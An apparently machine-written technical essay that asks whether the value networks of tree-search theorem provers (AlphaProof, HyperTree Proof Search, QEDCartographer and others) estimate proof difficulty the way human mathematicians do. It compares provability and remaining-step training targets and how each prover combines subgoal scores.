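# Do the value networks of tree-search theorem provers estimate difficulty as humans do?

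## How a tree-search prover works and where its value network fits

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Many recent provers work inside a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Some of these provers search a tree of possible proof steps, guided by a neural network. One part of the network, the policy, proposes steps. Another part, the value network or critic, scores statements that still need a proof. The score estimates either the chance that the prover will prove the statement or how much of the proof remains.

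Mathematicians, too, can often tell a routine lemma from a hard one before trying either. No published study appears to have tested directly whether the scores from a prover's value network agree with their judgments.

Nearly all the systems discussed here use the proof assistant Lean. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks each finished proof, whatever its source. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. He had found it with the aid of Anthropic's model Claude, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But the kernel only separates valid proofs from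 invalid ones. A search program also needs an estimate, at every step, of how far an unfinished proof is from the end, which the kernel doesn't provide.

### One theorem and its tree

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate the basic terms with a small theorem about natural numbers: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. Here the goal is n + k ≤ m + k and the hypothesis is n ≤ m. A tactic is one command to Lean, which closes a goal or replaces it with new goals. The tactic `induction k` replaces the starting goal with two:

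- the base case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0;
- the induction step, n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, with n + k ≤ m + k as an extra hypothesis.

The base case is identical to the hypothesis n ≤ m, so the tactic `exact`, which points Lean to a matching fact, closes it. For the induction step, the tactic `rw` rewrites the goal with a library theorem that removes the "+ 1" from both sides. The remaining goal matches the extra hypothesis, so a second `exact` finishes the proof. The whole proof takes four tactics, and its longest branch takes three.

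A prover starts with no indication that induction is the right tactic. Its search tree has the theorem at the root and one branch for each tactic it has tried. Besides the branch for `induction k`, there might be one that cites a library lemma stating this fact, which closes the goal at once. Another might use `clear`, a tactic that deletes a hypothesis. Lean would let the prover delete n ≤ m, but the remaining goal would be unprovable. The root is an OR node because only one of these tactics has to work. The two goals under `induction k` are children of an AND node because the induction fails unless both have proofs.

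Some goals can't safely be split this way. For example, a theorem may ask for a number with two properties, and a tactic may postpone choosing the number. Both new goals then contain the same placeholder, which Lean calls a metavariable, and a value that suits one goal can make the other impossible to prove. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for tree search in Lean, separates goals only when no such metavariables remain, and otherwise keeps them together in one node. Anyone who wants to show a prover's goals to human raters therefore has to check first that each node holds a single statement.

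The tree grows exponentially with depth, and Lample and colleagues point out several ways in which it is harder to search than the tree of a board game. The number of possible tactics at each goal is unlimited. A chess program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, but a prover must handle every subgoal that a tactic creates. A weak move in chess or Go seldom loses the game by itself, whereas a bad tactic often leaves an unprovable goal, on which the search can then use up its budget. The `clear` branch above leads to such a goal, and a low score from the critic keeps the search away from it.

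### One search cycle

Most of these provers adapt Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The search repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times, and each repetition is called a simulation. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), follows this pattern closely.

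**Selection.** The search starts at the root and follows one branch at each goal until it reaches a goal with no branches yet. At a goal s it takes the tactic a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here P(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives the tactic, N(s) counts the earlier choices at this goal, N(s,a) counts how often the search chose this tactic, and c sets the weight of exploration. Q(s,a) is the current estimate of how well the tactic turns out, computed from the critic's scores further down the tree. The second term is large for a tactic that the policy favours and the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as the search chooses the tactic more often, so early choices depend mostly on the policy and later ones on the value estimates.

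**Expansion.** The prover samples several tactics from the policy for the goal it has reached and runs each one in Lean. It discards tactics that produce errors, and AlphaProof also merges those that lead to the same result. Many valid tactics make no progress. Kripner and Straka (2026) report that NanoProof, an open prover modelled on AlphaProof, discarded 18% of otherwise valid tactics in one run because they led back to a goal already on the path.

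In the evaluation step, the value network scores the new goal with a prediction based only on the goal's text. Early Monte Carlo programs instead judged a board position by playing random games from it to the end.

**Back-propagation.** The search passes the score back up the path, updating its counts and estimates along the way. At an AND node, it must combine several scores into one. Lample and colleagues treat each score as a probability and multiply them. In a proof by induction, a base case that is already proved counts as 1, so if the critic gives the induction step 0.6, the whole induction gets 0.6. If the base case were still open with a score of 0.9, the product would be 0.54. Multiplying assumes that the subgoals succeed independently, an assumption they make for simplicity.

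AlphaProof's scores instead estimate the number of tactics still needed, expressed as a negative number. At an AND node, the search passes up the lowest score, which belongs to the longest remaining branch. A perfect critic would give the base case −1 and the induction step −2, so the AND node would get −2, and the induction tactic itself would bring the total to −3. (Counting the tactics in both branches would give −4.) Hubert and colleagues convert a score V for the selection formula by setting Q = γ^(−V−1), where γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the library lemma that finishes the proof in one step has a Q of 1, and induction has a Q of 0.81. The search therefore leans towards the shorter route, although both prove the theorem.

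As it descends the tree, AlphaProof reverses this preference at AND nodes. It replaces Q with 1 − Q and so turns first to the subgoal that looks hardest. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes the same policy as pursuing the proof's bottleneck. The reasoning is that if one subgoal is unprovable, the whole tactic fails and any time spent on its easy siblings is wasted. Lample and colleagues' search doesn't have to choose, because it descends into all the subgoals at once. Ranking subgoals is also the closest the critic comes to a task one could set a mathematician, namely judging which of two statements is harder. Hubert and colleagues describe the value output of AlphaProof's network as "estimating proof difficulty".

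To test how much the critic adds, Lample and colleagues replaced all its scores with a constant 0.5. On test theorems from Metamath, a proof language with much simpler rules than Lean's, the share proved within eight attempts fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. On a collection of 160 mathematical identities, the share proved at some point during training fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. The critic clearly helps, but the policy alone achieves most of the prover's success rate. Some designs may not need a critic. Kripner and Straka note that the developers of BFS-Prover, which had a large pretrained policy and no learned critic, argued that a simple best-first search can outperform Monte Carlo tree search in that setting. It is unsettled whether this also applies to provers that split goals and train a critic. A critic can misjudge many goals and still improve the search, so a prover's success rate is weak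 evidence that its scores resemble human ideas of difficulty.

The value network is usually part of the same network that proposes tactics. In AlphaProof, a single encoder turns the goal into an internal representation, and both the policy and the value estimate use it. The value estimate can therefore use whatever the network has learned about mathematics in order to propose tactics.

### What the scores could be following

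Search effort is the amount of computation a given prover uses to find a proof, measured, for example, by the number of simulations. Human difficulty is how hard people find a problem, as shown by their success rates, scores or times, or by expert ratings. Changing the prover, for example by training it, changes the search effort but not the human difficulty.

As AlphaProof trained, olympiad problems became easier for it but no easier for human contestants. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search.

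Because value networks learn largely from their own prover's searches, the default expectation is that their scores track how much search a proof takes. The scores might still agree with human judgment, perhaps because both reflect the mathematics. If every proof of a statement is long and requires an unusual idea, the statement will be hard for people and programs alike. Or the network may have learned human judgments from human writing. AlphaProof was trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps written by people, before it learned from any search of its own. A correlation between scores and human ratings would not by itself distinguish these explanations.

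It is also quite possible that the networks' estimates of difficulty agree little with human ones. Lean has tactics that prove whole classes of inequalities in one line, including some that a student would have to work at. Conversely, Lample and colleagues remark that even seemingly simple statements can be frustratingly hard to formalize.

### Value-guided search in 2026

AlphaProof was the state of the art in formal proving in July 2024, when it and a separate geometry system together reached a silver-medal score at that year's IMO. Much of the strongest formal proving is now done by language-model agents that write a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and fix the proof.

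*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof Nexus. Its agents draft a proof with gaps and then try to fill them, and the full version can hand individual goals to AlphaProof. In the paper's main illustration, AlphaProof proved several lemmas but failed on one, so the agent broke that lemma into smaller statements, which AlphaProof then proved. The full system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. When the team reran those nine with a basic agent that had only a language model and the Lean compiler, it solved them all, though at a higher cost on the hardest. AlphaProof's tree search, working alone, solved none of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift "from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". But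 AlphaProof's failure doesn't show that tree search itself was at fault, because the basic agent also solved none of the nine when it ran on smaller language models.

Nexus still has something like a value estimate. A cheaper language model compares unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and uses the ratings in a formula similar to the selection formula above to choose what to work on next. But the ratings come from a general-purpose model reading a draft, whereas a critic like AlphaProof's learns its scores from proofs.

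By October the simple loops had achieved better results. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave frontier language models an efficient connection to Lean and imposed no search structure. Their system solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam undergraduate competition, and all six problems of the 2026 IMO. It also solved 78 of 100 formalized research problems with known solutions, compared with AlphaProof's 50. An inexpensive open-weight model in the same loop matched AlphaProof's 50 at an estimated cost below 30 cents per problem.

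Learned values are still in use, some of them in systems that also rely heavily on language models. *Aristotle* combines a value-guided search with a component that writes informal proofs and breaks them into lemmas, and it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO. In *VERITAS* (2026), a critic scores the verified beginnings of proofs between 0 and 1, and the search uses the scores to choose which one to extend. *Compile to Compress* (2026) applies a learned value to the repair of whole proofs, so the value network evaluates a failed attempt together with the compiler's error messages rather than a goal alone.

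The classical design is now used mainly in small open provers. Wang and colleagues released Reaper-1 in November 2026. It has 1.7 billion parameters and proves 79.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. That is a strong result for its size, but Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out because current models can solve nearly all of it. Kripner and Straka report 50.8% with 16 attempts for NanoProof, which used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. They don't accept that search is obsolete, and consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large language models at equal compute.

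Access to a prover matters more than its benchmark rank for studying what its value network has learned. DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code or training data. Reaper-1's weights are public, and Kripner and Straka have released NanoProof's weights, training data and pipeline, so outside researchers can compute the score of any goal and inspect the activations that produced it.

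## What the value network is trained to predict

Two value networks can give the same goal very different but compatible scores because their developers trained them on different targets. One network might output 0.6, a provability estimate, meaning that the prover has a 60% chance of proving the goal. Another might output −12, a remaining-steps estimate, meaning that the proof needs twelve more tactics. A few networks produce scores that have no unit and only rank goals. Mathematicians can also be asked either how likely they are to prove a goal or how long the proof would be, and a network's scores could match their answers to one question but not the other.

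### The chance of finding a proof

Lample and colleagues trained their critic to estimate the probability that a statement is provable. Taken literally, this is an odd quantity, since a statement either has a proof or doesn't. But whether a particular prover will find a proof is uncertain, and they accordingly describe the critic as an estimate of "our ability to find a proof for this goal".

The critic is the same transformer as the policy, used differently. The program feeds it the goal and a marker that requests a judgment instead of a tactic, and then allows only two possible next tokens, one for "provable" and one for "unprovable". The score c(g) of a goal g is the probability of the "provable" token:

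c(g) = P(provable | g)

In each simulation the search selects a partial proof and works out a value v(g) for every goal in it. A goal that the search has already proved gets 1. An invalid goal, one where everything the policy suggested has failed, gets 0. An open goal at the edge of the tree gets the critic's score c(g). Where a tactic has split g into subgoals g₁ to gₖ, the value is their product:

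v(g) = v(g₁) · v(g₂) · … · v(gₖ)

Applied all the way up, this rule makes the value of the theorem equal to the product of the scores of all its open goals. The depth of the tree doesn't enter into it, but the number of open goals does. Twenty open goals that each score 0.95 give the theorem a value of only 0.36. For each tactic t, the search adds up the values from successive simulations as W(g,t), counts the simulations as N(g,t), and uses the average as its estimate:

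Q(g,t) = W(g,t) / N(g,t)

The rule assumes that subgoals succeed independently, and the product can be wrong if they don't. With subgoals at 0.9 and 0.6, the chance of proving both could be anything from 0.5 to 0.6. The error grows with the number of subgoals. Ten subgoals at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, but if all ten depend on one lemma that the policy finds nine times in ten, the chance of proving them all is 0.9. Subgoals of the same theorem often need similar facts, so the rule probably tends to underestimate the chance of success for tactics that create many subgoals.

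The training labels come from the prover's own searches, including those that fail. When a search ends, the program collects labels as follows:

- A solved goal gets the label 1.
- An invalid goal gets the label 0.
- An unresolved goal gets W(g,t\*) / N(g,t\*), where t\* is the tactic that the search currently ranks highest, provided that the search has visited the goal often enough.

If the best tactic at an unresolved goal has a total value of 10 over 40 simulations, the critic learns to output 0.25 for that goal.

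Only the label 1 is a fact about mathematics alone. A label of 0 means that Lean rejected every tactic the policy sampled, or that each one led to another invalid goal. A true statement also gets a 0 if its proof needs a lemma that the policy never proposes, and the label can change to 1 once the policy improves. The label of an unresolved goal is mostly an average of the critic's own earlier scores for goals further down, corrected by whatever the search proved or ruled out there. It also depends on the search settings, which the program draws at random for each attempt. Human-written proofs train the policy beforehand but supply no labels for the critic, which starts learning only when the searches begin.

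The fractional labels for unresolved goals are important. Lample and colleagues compared a critic trained on them with a "hard" critic, trained on 1 for solved goals and 0 for everything else. On their collection of mathematical identities, the search proved 78.1% during training with fractional labels but only 63.1% with hard ones, which was worse than with no critic. A search leaves many goals unfinished that it could have proved with more time, and the hard labels train the critic to score them all as unprovable. The difference was small on Metamath. The search proved 67.6% of the validation theorems with the hard critic, 68.6% with fractional labels and 64.8% without a critic, so separating proved goals from all others gave most of the critic's benefit. On the test theorems, the two critics tied.

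### The number of tactics left

AlphaProof's value network counts steps. Hubert and colleagues set up proving as a reinforcement-learning problem in which every tactic earns a reward of −1, so that the prover does best by finding short proofs. The return G of a goal is the total reward from that point until the proof is complete. For a finished proof one can compute it from the end backwards:

- G = −1 if the next tactic closes the goal;
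- G = −1 + G′ if the next tactic leaves one goal, with return G′;
- G = −1 + min(G₁, …, Gₖ) if the next tactic leaves k independent subgoals.

The value of a goal is therefore minus the number of tactics on the longest branch of its proof.

Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum of the subgoals' returns because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. They acknowledge that the sum would seem more natural, because it counts every tactic in the proof. Suppose that one tactic leaves two subgoals of six tactics each, while another leaves subgoals of one and eleven. The sum is −12 in both cases, but the minimum is −6 for the even split and −11 for the uneven one, so the search favours the even split. But the value no longer measures the length of the proof as a reader would see it. Ten subgoals of five tactics each make a proof ten times as long as a single subgoal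 of five tactics, and the minimum is −5 in both cases.

The value part of the network outputs a probability distribution over possible returns, divided into 64 bins according to Hubert and colleagues' supplementary tables. The search then uses the expected return, which loses some information. For example, the expected return is −12 both when the network splits its probability evenly between 2 and 22 remaining tactics and when it puts all of it on 12. A mathematician would describe these two situations very differently, and might say of the first that "either there's a trick or this is going to be long". Anyone with access to the network could inspect the whole distribution.

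AlphaProof first trains on human-written proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalized mathematics, and its value network learns from them to predict how many steps remain. During reinforcement learning, 90% of each training batch comes from proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof has found, and 10% from Mathlib. The batches include disproofs because half of AlphaProof's attempts are to prove the negation of the statement. In those attempts, the value network predicts how many steps remain to disprove the statement.

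AlphaProof's value network is trained only on goals with completed proofs, so failed searches contribute nothing to its training. The critic that Lample and colleagues trained, by contrast, learns a value of 0 for goals where everything failed. AlphaProof's network instead learns to predict how long a proof will be if one is found. For an unprovable goal, such as one that results from deleting a necessary hypothesis, this question has no correct answer, and the network's output is an extrapolation from provable goals. The network may still predict a large number of steps, which would be useful to the search, but no training example teaches it to do so.

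The training objective gives the value error a weight of 0.001 and the policy error a weight of 1. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance because the two errors are on different scales, but it suggests that learning to predict tactics shapes the shared encoder more than learning to predict proof length does.

The supplement gives the discount factor in the conversion Q = γ^(−V−1) as 0.99, so Q falls slowly as the number of remaining tactics grows. It is 0.895 with 12 tactics left and still 0.53 with 64 left. The search assigns an untried tactic its parent's predicted value minus a penalty of 32, as though the tactic led 32 steps further from the end of the proof, which multiplies Q by about 0.72. This penalty is larger than most differences between the critic's estimates for neighbouring goals.

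### One goal under three rules

Suppose a tactic splits a goal into two subgoals. The first needs 3 more tactics, and the prover has a 0.9 chance of proving it. The second needs 12, and the chance is 0.6. The product rule multiplies the two probabilities to give 0.54. AlphaProof takes the minimum of the values −3 and −12, which is −12, whereas adding them would give −15. In the selection formula, the longer branch has a Q of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895.

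B and C are two more goals to compare with A. The subgoals of B are short, but each depends on a step that the policy often misses. The subgoals of C are longer and more routine.

| Goal | Chance of proving each subgoal | Tactics left in each | Product | Minimum return | Sum of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.6 | 3 and 12 | 0.54 | −12 | −15 |
| B | 0.7 and 0.7 | 5 and 5 | 0.49 | −5 | −10 |
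| C | 0.8 and 0.8 | 10 and 10 | 0.64 | −10 | −20 |

The product ranks A above B, while the minimum and the sum both rank B above A. The minimum ranks C above A because C's longest branch is shorter, but the sum ranks A above C because A's proof is shorter overall. The three rules order the goals differently even though they use the same subgoal estimates, which could all be perfectly accurate.

Human ratings could therefore agree with one critic and disagree with another even when both critics predict their targets correctly. Mathematicians would agree with the product rule if they rated C the easiest of the three because its steps are routine, but with the sum if they rated it the most tedious.

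### Other estimates of success

Gauthier (2021), in *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, trained a provability critic for TacticToe, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4. Mathematicians' instinct for whether to persist with a line of work or switch to another inspired the critic, but its labels come from TacticToe's successful searches, not from human judgment. A goal is labeled positive if the search proved it and negative otherwise, even if it went unproved only because the search spent its time on other goals. As in the product rule above, the search multiplies the scores of all the goals that a tactic leaves.

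The network classified 84.7% of the held-out examples correctly, but 82% of all the examples were negative, so a network that always answered "not proved" would have done nearly as well. The effect on proving was correspondingly small. With 30 seconds per theorem, TacticToe proved 8,812 of 15,948 library theorems without the critic and 8,913 with it, gaining 239 and losing 138.

*DT-Solver* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2023) trained a separate network to predict whether a path through the search tree belongs to a proof. The label is 1 if the path proves the theorem and 0 if it doesn't. The network was right 66.4% of the time when given only the current state of the proof, and 70.7% of the time when given every state and tactic since the start. An earlier kind of critic, retrained for comparison, was right 63.6% of the time.

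These gains in accuracy hardly helped the search. The prover proved between 47.6% and 49.6% of the Mathlib test theorems with the learned critics, and 47.9% with only the policy's own probabilities. The most accurate critic reached 48.4%, less than the one that read only the current and previous states. Wang and colleagues found that long paths often didn't fit into the most accurate critic's input, so their beginnings were cut off. They also blame the policy, which often failed to produce the right tactic even when the critic had directed the search to the right place. This is another reason to judge a critic by its scores for individual goals rather than by the prover's success rate.

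In *HunyuanProver*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) describe Tencent's prover, which has two critics with different targets. The process critic estimates provability. They write that ideally human experts would rate the quality of each node in the search tree, but that the cost would be too high. Instead, they label a node +1 if the search reached a complete proof from it and −1 if it didn't, and train the critic to minimize the squared error. With these labels the best possible output is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of similar nodes that lead to a proof, so an output of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.6. The search labels are explicitly a cheaper substitute for human judgment, and nobody seems to have checked how good a substitute they are.

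With one version of the policy, Monte Carlo tree search with the process critic proved 66.4% of the miniF2F test problems, while a simpler best-first search guided by the policy's own confidence proved 62.7%. Li and colleagues changed the search method and the critic at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the critic.

The critic in *VERITAS* also outputs a number between 0 and 1, but it is a language model prompted for a score, so its scores have not been fitted to actual success rates in search. If the critic gives a partial proof a very low score and a longer search then completes the proof, the score was too low. If longer searches also fail, the theorem may be unprovable from that point or may only need still more search.

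### Other ways of counting steps

Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, in *QEDCartographer*, use a scale that looks like a probability and isn't one. Their prover works in the proof assistant Coq, and the value of a goal is

V = γ^(number of steps left)

with γ = 0.9 in their illustration. When a tactic produces several goals, the prover multiplies their values, as HyperTree Proof Search does, but here multiplying adds up the steps. In their example, an induction leaves a base case that needs one step, with a value of 0.9, and an inductive case that needs five, with a value of 0.59. The product is 0.53, or 0.9⁶, for six steps in total. With γ = 0.99, the subgoals of goal A in the table above would get values of 0.970 and 0.886, and their product would be 0.860, which stands for 15 steps. The product of their provabilities was 0.54. The arithmetic is the same, but the two numbers measure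 different things, and the step count needs no assumption that the subgoals succeed independently.

Another advantage of the scale is that it can represent dead ends, which are absent from AlphaProof's training. If every tactic that the policy suggests for a goal produces an error, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues train the value towards 0, which corresponds to infinitely many steps. For other goals, they start with the length of the human-written proof and replace it whenever the prover finds a shorter one. To save training time and drop trivial cases, they kept only goals whose known proofs took three to five steps, so the network's estimates for long proofs are based on little direct evidence.

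QEDCartographer's search picks the partial proof with the smallest estimated total length, counting both the steps already taken and those still to come. On the theorem n + 0 = n, it first tried a plausible opening step, but the estimates for everything that followed were worse, so it went back to induction, which finished the proof. The older prover Proverbot9001, which follows the most probable tactics first, used up its reduced time limit without going back to induction. On a large benchmark of Coq projects, QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of the test theorems and Proverbot9001 19.8%. Where both succeeded, QEDCartographer's proofs were on average 26% shorter and took 27% less time to find.

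HunyuanProver's second critic predicts the number of remaining steps up to 64, with anything longer counted as 64. Exact numbers are hard to learn because long proofs are rare in the training data, so Li and colleagues train the critic to narrow the range by halves. If the range were 1 to 8, it would express 6 by choosing 5 to 8, then 5 to 6, then 6. The search compares two goals by the coarsest choice first and uses the finer ones only to break ties, so an error in the finest choice rarely matters. The experiment on this critic is the better controlled of the two, because the policy and the best-first search were kept the same. The critic raised the share of miniF2F test problems proved from 64.8% to 68.4%. The search also found more long proofs, although its proofs of some of the easiest theorems became longer than necessary.

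George, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested directly in *LeanProgress* how well a network can predict the number of steps left in a proof. They ran an existing prover on theorems from Mathlib and Lean Workbook Plus, a large collection of automatically formalized problems, and kept the shortest proof it found for each theorem. Most were short, and the average was 2.5 steps, so they discarded 99% of the data from proofs of five steps or fewer and kept everything from proofs of more than twenty, which raised the average to 10.1. They then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the number of steps left.

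The model gave the exact number of remaining steps for 75.8% of the test states, and its average error was 3.15 steps, so when it was wrong, it was off by about 13 steps on average. It seems either to recognize the rest of a proof or to make a large error.

The 75.8% accuracy is for a model that was also given the tactics used so far. Without them, the accuracy was 62.5% and the average error 5.08 steps. The way a prover reached a goal can't change which proofs the goal has, so the history must help in some other way. George and colleagues suggest that it indicates the overall strategy, such as repeated use of logarithms. If they are right, the model partly predicts how this prover tends to continue, as well as how far the goal is from a proof. Because the model's input includes the history, the same goal can receive different scores when it is reached in different ways, and an experimenter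 who shows people only the goal gives them less information than the model had.

The step estimate is useful in a search only when combined with the policy. George and colleagues scored each state with a weighted average of the predicted steps and the policy's log probabilities. With a weight of 0.2 on the steps, the prover solved 45.2% of the Mathlib test theorems, up from 41.4% without the step estimate. With the full weight on the steps, it solved 18.5%.

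### Scores that only rank goals

If a critic is used only to choose between goals, its scores don't need a unit. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, trained their critic on pairs of proof states, with the method developers use to train chatbot reward models from human preferences. The critic learns to give the better state in each pair a higher score, but no person chooses which state is better. In one type of pair, both states lie on the same successful proof path, and the one closer to the end counts as better. A path with five states provides ten such pairs. In the other type, a state on the path counts as better than a sibling, a state that a different tactic produced at the same point and that didn't lead to a proof.

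Half of the attempts used this critic and half used the policy's probabilities. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination proved 65.9% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 59.4% when all the attempts relied on the policy. In the main training run, the critic-guided search also found longer proofs, with an average length of 4.44, compared with 1.66 for the policy-guided search.

Both states in a pair always come from the same theorem, so training does not determine how scores should compare across theorems. In principle, all the scores for one theorem could rise by 10 without violating any pair. Late in training, Wu and colleagues nevertheless had the critic score all the unproved problems and continued the search only on the top half. This may well have worked, since a network could learn signs of progress that apply to any theorem, but they had no stable measure of the critic's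 quality, which they name as a limitation. The lack of a common scale is a serious drawback when comparing the critic with human difficulty ratings, which usually rank whole problems against each other. Comparing two goals in the same proof would be a fairer test of this critic.

The value function in *Compile to Compress*, which scores failed attempts at whole proofs, also learns from pairs. In a sequence of repairs that ends in a correct proof, a later attempt counts as better than an earlier one. If an attempt never led to a correct proof, the bare problem counts as better than that attempt, which trains the value function to favour starting afresh over repairing a draft that is unlikely to succeed. The search then picks the next attempt at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so even a low-scoring draft has some chance of being picked. The score ranks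 drafts by their condition. An easy theorem with a terrible draft can score below a hard theorem with a nearly finished one, so the score reflects difficulty only indirectly.

### Proof length and search cost

A short proof can be very hard to find. Most of a prover's search effort goes into tactics that don't appear in the finished proof, and an estimate of the remaining steps doesn't count them.

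One of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement is an extreme case. The second problem of the 2020 IMO concerns real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof consists of two tactics. The first applies a weighted form of the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for nonlinear inequalities, with that result and the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a among its hints. Given this proof, the correct value for the problem is −2, the same as for any lemma that takes two routine tactics. But the policy has to generate the right theorem, arguments and hints from a very large number of plausible alternatives.

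A short proof can take far more attempts to find than a long one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a prover samples one tactic after another, without tree search, and starts again whenever it fails. If a proof has two tactics and the policy gives each a probability of 0.01, the prover needs 10,000 attempts on average. If a proof has twelve tactics with a probability of 0.9 each, it needs between three and four. Tree search greatly reduces the first figure, because the prover can keep the first tactic while it looks for the second, but the two-tactic proof usually still takes more attempts. A perfect remaining-steps critic would still rate the two-tactic proof as much closer to completion.

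Gauthier gives two examples of proofs that TacticToe found under the same time limit. Its five-tactic proof that a set with a single element has a diameter of 0 took 28.2 seconds to find, while its six-tactic proof that a linear function maps a subspace to a subspace took only 16.7 seconds. The longest branch of each proof has four tactics, so the minimum rule would score the theorems equally.

Across many problems, proof length and the processor time needed to find a proof do rise together to some extent. For each problem, Wu and colleagues divided the total processor time of all attempts by the number of attempts that succeeded. The average processor time per success rose with the length of the shortest known proof, but it varied widely among problems with proofs of the same length, and it was high for some problems with the shortest proofs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because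 the prover improved during the run, so early versions could fail many times at a problem before a later version solved it in a few steps. If so, the measurement reflects the processor time used by a whole series of provers rather than by any one of them.

Problems without a known proof use compute but provide no proof length to train on. In the same run, 98.5% of the roughly 21,000 processor-days went to the 83% of problems that remained unsolved. A remaining-steps critic can't learn from these problems, but a provability critic can, because failure is one of its labels. Whether a prover succeeds within its budget depends directly on how much search the proof would take, so a provability estimate is a much closer measure of the amount of search than a remaining-steps estimate is. This is consistent with the poor result George and colleagues got from step predictions alone. The number of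 remaining steps is of limited use to a search without some indication of whether the policy can find those steps, which the log probabilities provide in their combined score.

Proof length also depends on what counts as one step. A single call to `nlinarith` may replace a page of algebra and may run for a long time. Lample and colleagues selected the best of several proofs for training their policy by number of steps in Metamath, where every step is a simple substitution, and by the total processor time of the tactics in Lean.

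AlphaProof's training system responds to search cost, but outside the value network. It gives each problem an initial budget of 250 simulations and increases the budget by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. The value network is not trained to predict any of these numbers. If AlphaProof's scores agreed with human ratings of difficulty, ruling out search cost as the explanation would not be enough, because the network learned to predict proof length and people may also find long proofs hard.

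## How training pulls the estimate towards or away from human difficulty

None of the critics described so far learned from human ratings of difficulty. Any human judgment in their scores must have come indirectly from the texts, proofs and problems that people wrote. Several features of training also make the scores less likely to match human ratings.

### The human material in AlphaProof's training

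Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof's network went through 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text roughly 50 times in pretraining. Such text contains many remarks about difficulty. Textbooks star their harder exercises, authors call a step routine, and contestants complain online about particular olympiad problems. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may have included discussions of past competition problems. Only during pretraining could explicit human judgments of difficulty have entered the system in any quantity.

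Those remarks could influence a score only indirectly. The value head, which outputs the score, learned nothing from pretraining, where the task was to predict text. Hubert and colleagues also removed all Lean code from the corpus, so the network was trained on remarks about difficulty in ordinary language, whereas the value head scores goals written in Lean. A forum comment about an inequality could affect the score of its formal version only if the encoder represented the two in similar ways. This is plausible, since language models transfer a good deal of knowledge between languages, but nobody appears to have tested it on AlphaProof.

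The choice of pretraining text may also matter. Lample and colleagues pretrained their network on about 6 billion tokens from the source files of mathematics papers. They found that this worked better than adding other material such as GitHub code or Math StackExchange, a site where people ask for help with mathematics. The text that best prepares a prover may therefore contain relatively few remarks about what learners find hard.

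The value head's first labels are the step counts of Mathlib proofs. People wrote these proofs, but the counts aren't judgments of difficulty. A finished proof doesn't record how long its author spent on it or what failed. Its length also depends on writing style, since one contributor may put three rewrites on three lines and another may combine them in a single tactic.

Mathlib keeps its 10% share of every batch throughout reinforcement learning. Over a million training steps with 4,096 examples each, that amounts to about 410 million draws from the Mathlib data, or nearly 1,400 for each of its 300,000 examples. The human step counts therefore still influence the value head long after AlphaProof starts learning from its own proofs.

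The other 90% comes from proofs and disproofs of statements that mostly originated in problems people wrote for other people. A language model translated about a million of these problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. The collection therefore reflects human ideas about what is worth asking and how hard a problem should be. But AlphaProof receives only the statements, all in the same format, with nothing to mark an olympiad problem as harder than a school exercise.

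Translation further weakens the link between the estimate and human difficulty, because a famous hard problem can enter the training data as several easy ones. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, the translator produced a correct version of 60% of a representative set of IMO problems. Hubert and colleagues kept the wrong versions, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any well-formed statement, and they note that it often resolved these quickly.

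AlphaProof then selects statements to practise on according to its past results. A problem that it has solved in some recent attempts but not in others gets full weight. One that it keeps failing gets a tenth of that, and one that it proves every time gets a thousandth. Most of the new training data therefore comes from problems at the limit of the prover's current ability, which need not be near the limit of a student's. The value head gets the least practice on goals that are trivial or hopeless for AlphaProof, so its scores there deserve the least trust.

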